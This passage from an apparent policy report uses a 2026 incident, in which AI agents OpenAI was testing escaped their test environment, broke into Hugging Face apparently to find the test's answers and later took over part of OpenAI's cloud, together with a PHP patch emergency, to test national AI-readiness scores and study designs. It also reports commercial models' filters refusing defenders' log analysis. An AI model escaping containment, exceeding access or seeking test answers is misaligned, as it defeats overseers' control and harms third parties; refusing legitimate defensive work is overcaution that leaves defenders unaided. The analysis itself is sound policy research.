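In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to look for the answers to the test. The main sources are Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

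| Date in 2026 | Who | What they learned or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | Saw agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Received an alert and decided not to stop the test |
| Mid-July | Hugging Face | Detected the intrusion and shut it down |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Disclosed the attack, which it had reported to law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible |
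| 21 July | OpenAI | Announced that its own models were responsible |
| 10 August | California's emergency office | Told legislators that the law had not required a report |
| 26 August | OpenAI | Published a technical report describing the earlier warnings |

OpenAI, the company responsible for the attack, had its first warning about seven weeks before Hugging Face stopped it. Hugging Face contained the intrusion without any warning or help from OpenAI. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI's agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

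California had the formal arrangements that a readiness score would measure. Since January, state law had required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state's emergency office accepts these reports confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

The difficulty was how the law defines an incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of its four categories require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They think the break-in may have met some of these conditions, but find it much less clear that it met them all. A state official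 told the August hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

A yes-or-no question about whether developers must report incidents would therefore have given California a mark that was accurate but misleading. New York and Illinois have passed laws with the same definition, so counting laws would mislead in the same way. The European Union's AI Act has a different limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the Act's reporting duty applies once a model is on the market, whereas OpenAI attributes most of the break-in to an internal research model that it had never released.

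A broader definition might not have been enough either. A report due 15 days after the June alert would have arrived on 12 July, apparently the weekend when the agents were moving through Hugging Face's systems. Counting the 15 days from late May would have given officials about a month. They would still have needed the power to act on the report and staff who could interpret it. Arnold and Llerena note that the existing laws require reports to include little more than a date and a brief summary.

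State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes that his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. Wiener has an obvious interest in saying so, but that bill would also have required annual outside audits, which might have found weaknesses in OpenAI's testing before July.

Hugging Face's response relied on a capability that country scores are unlikely to capture. Its staff needed AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions, but the safety filters on commercial models blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff switched to a model they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Keeping a suitable model ready takes few resources, and a ministry could easily add it to an exercise.

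Public authorities mostly acted after the danger had passed. By late August, 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve documents, and Alabama's attorney general had sent a subpoena. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reported that members of both parties in Congress had also proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that OpenAI itself had asked for a tougher state law. In December, Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, described Democrats planning investigations and Republicans complaining that federal agencies were not enforcing existing laws.

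These reactions could raise a country's readiness score. An index that gives credit for new laws and enforcement might rate the US higher after the break-in than before it. A researcher who used the later score would then mistake responses to the break-in for preparations made before it.

The case has two main weaknesses as a test of response. No comparable company or country faced the same agents, and most of the evidence about the warnings comes from OpenAI. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour, but they agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to assess how well the company had responded. Their access covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July.

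KQED notes that nobody knows how many similar incidents companies have not disclosed. Arnold and Llerena write that under voluntary reporting, companies that disclose more attract more scrutiny. An incident count would therefore penalise companies for disclosing more.

### The emergency fixes to PHP

On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP released fixes for two critical security flaws. PHP is a programming language that runs some 70 percent of websites, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). Researchers had found several bugs in 2024 but thought that attackers couldn't exploit them, so the maintainers did not fix them. In 2026, a team called Calif used AI to help show that attackers could exploit them, and told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the software.

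The maintainers were slow to act partly because they misjudged the danger. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of them already knew about the problem. A country's plans and agencies would not have changed that judgement unless somebody had been responsible for rechecking old bugs as AI improved.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first known attack attempt came on 17 October, four days before the fixes, and that mass activity began soon after their release. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes website operators around the world hurrying to update. Many first had to work out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).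 An organisation with an up-to-date inventory of its software could have found out within minutes whether it used PHP.

Journalists disagreed about how the event turned out. On 30 October, Whittaker described a wave of mass hacks as "largely averted", but five days later Ferreira's article appeared under a headline about the attack ravaging servers. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the event had been a real emergency or an overreaction.

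A successful response makes it hard to tell how serious the danger was. If attackers broke into few servers, the quick repairs may have worked, or the danger may have been small from the start. Researchers could find out by comparing similar servers whose operators updated them at different times. If servers updated after a week suffered many more break-ins than those updated within hours, the danger was real and speed mattered.

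The PHP event could be a much better test of country scores than the Hugging Face break-in, because the same flaws became public everywhere on the same day. Researchers could scan the internet and record what share of each country's vulnerable servers had the fix after one day and after one week. This measure would not depend on news coverage or on anyone admitting a break-in.

It would test general cyber defence more than AI policy, since the flaws were ordinary bugs that AI helped to expose. The UN telecommunications agency's cybersecurity index might therefore predict the results better than a score limited to AI rules. Servers also don't always belong to the country where they are located. If a clinic in Kenya rents space from an American hosting company that updates automatically, a quick repair isn't evidence of Kenya's readiness.

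### How many countries a test would need

Even with a good outcome measure, a small study could easily miss a real relationship. The chance that a study detects a correlation that really exists is its statistical power, and researchers usually aim for 80 percent. A standard approximation for the number of countries they need is:

**n = ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ z)² + 3, where z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))**

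Here r is the absolute value of the true correlation. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance threshold, and the 0.84 to 80 percent power. The absolute correlation between the GHS Index and COVID-19 mortality, after adjusting for age, is 0.39. For r = 0.39, z is 0.412, and the formula gives (2.80 ÷ 0.412)² + 3, or about 49 countries.

| True correlation | Countries needed for 80% power | Chance of detecting it with 24 countries |
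|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 29 | 71% |
| 0.39 | 49 | 47% |
| 0.30 | 85 | 29% |
| 0.20 | 194 | 15% |

A study using the World Internet Conference's ratings of 24 countries would have about an even chance of missing a correlation of 0.39, so a null result would be weak evidence that the ratings are useless. With 24 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.39, every significant result in the expected direction will therefore overstate it.

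A correlation of 0.39 is also optimistic. It depends on one group's estimates of deaths, and AI outcomes would probably be noisier. If half of the variation in the outcome measure were random error, the expected correlation would fall to 0.28 (0.39 × √0.5), and researchers would need about 101 countries. They would need even more if many of the countries shared laws, as members of the European Union do.

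The larger AI indices cover enough countries for a study with adequate statistical power, but they score countries on using AI, so the study could still fail to test preparedness for AI risks. The assessment that focuses on risk would have to cover at least twice as many countries as it does now to support such a study.

### A fair test

Researchers would need to fix the scores and their weights before the event, so that laws passed in response to it could not raise the scores. They would also name the outcome and the period in advance, such as the share of vulnerable servers updated within seven days of the next critical flaw in widely used software. A separate test could use the number of break-ins, but researchers would have to adjust for exposure and reporting.

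Two invented countries illustrate the adjustment:

| | Country C | Country D |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable servers when the flaw became public | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| Break-ins reported in the first month | 240 | 40 |
| Estimated share of break-ins reported | 60% | 20% |
| Estimated total break-ins | 400 | 200 |
| Break-ins per 1,000 vulnerable servers | 10 | 40 |

Country C reported six times as many break-ins as Country D, but it also had eight times as many vulnerable servers and reported a larger share of its break-ins. After adjusting for both differences, D's estimated rate of break-ins per vulnerable server is four times C's. Like adjusting for age in the COVID-19 studies, this adjustment could reverse the conclusion about a readiness score.

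Adjusting for exposure can hide some of the benefit of being prepared. For example, Country C's government may have reduced the number of vulnerable servers by persuading companies to retire old software. Dividing break-ins by the number of vulnerable servers left would leave out the benefit of that reduction. Researchers could avoid this by also reporting break-ins per 1,000 servers of any kind.

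They should also compare the score's predictions with those from income per head alone, and decide beforehand how much better the score has to do.

The estimated reporting shares would matter as much as the death estimates did for COVID-19. If Country D had really reported 60 percent of its break-ins, its rate would be 13 per 1,000, close to C's. Researchers could estimate the shares by inspecting a random sample of servers themselves, with the owners' permission. They should publish the method before anyone knows which countries did well.
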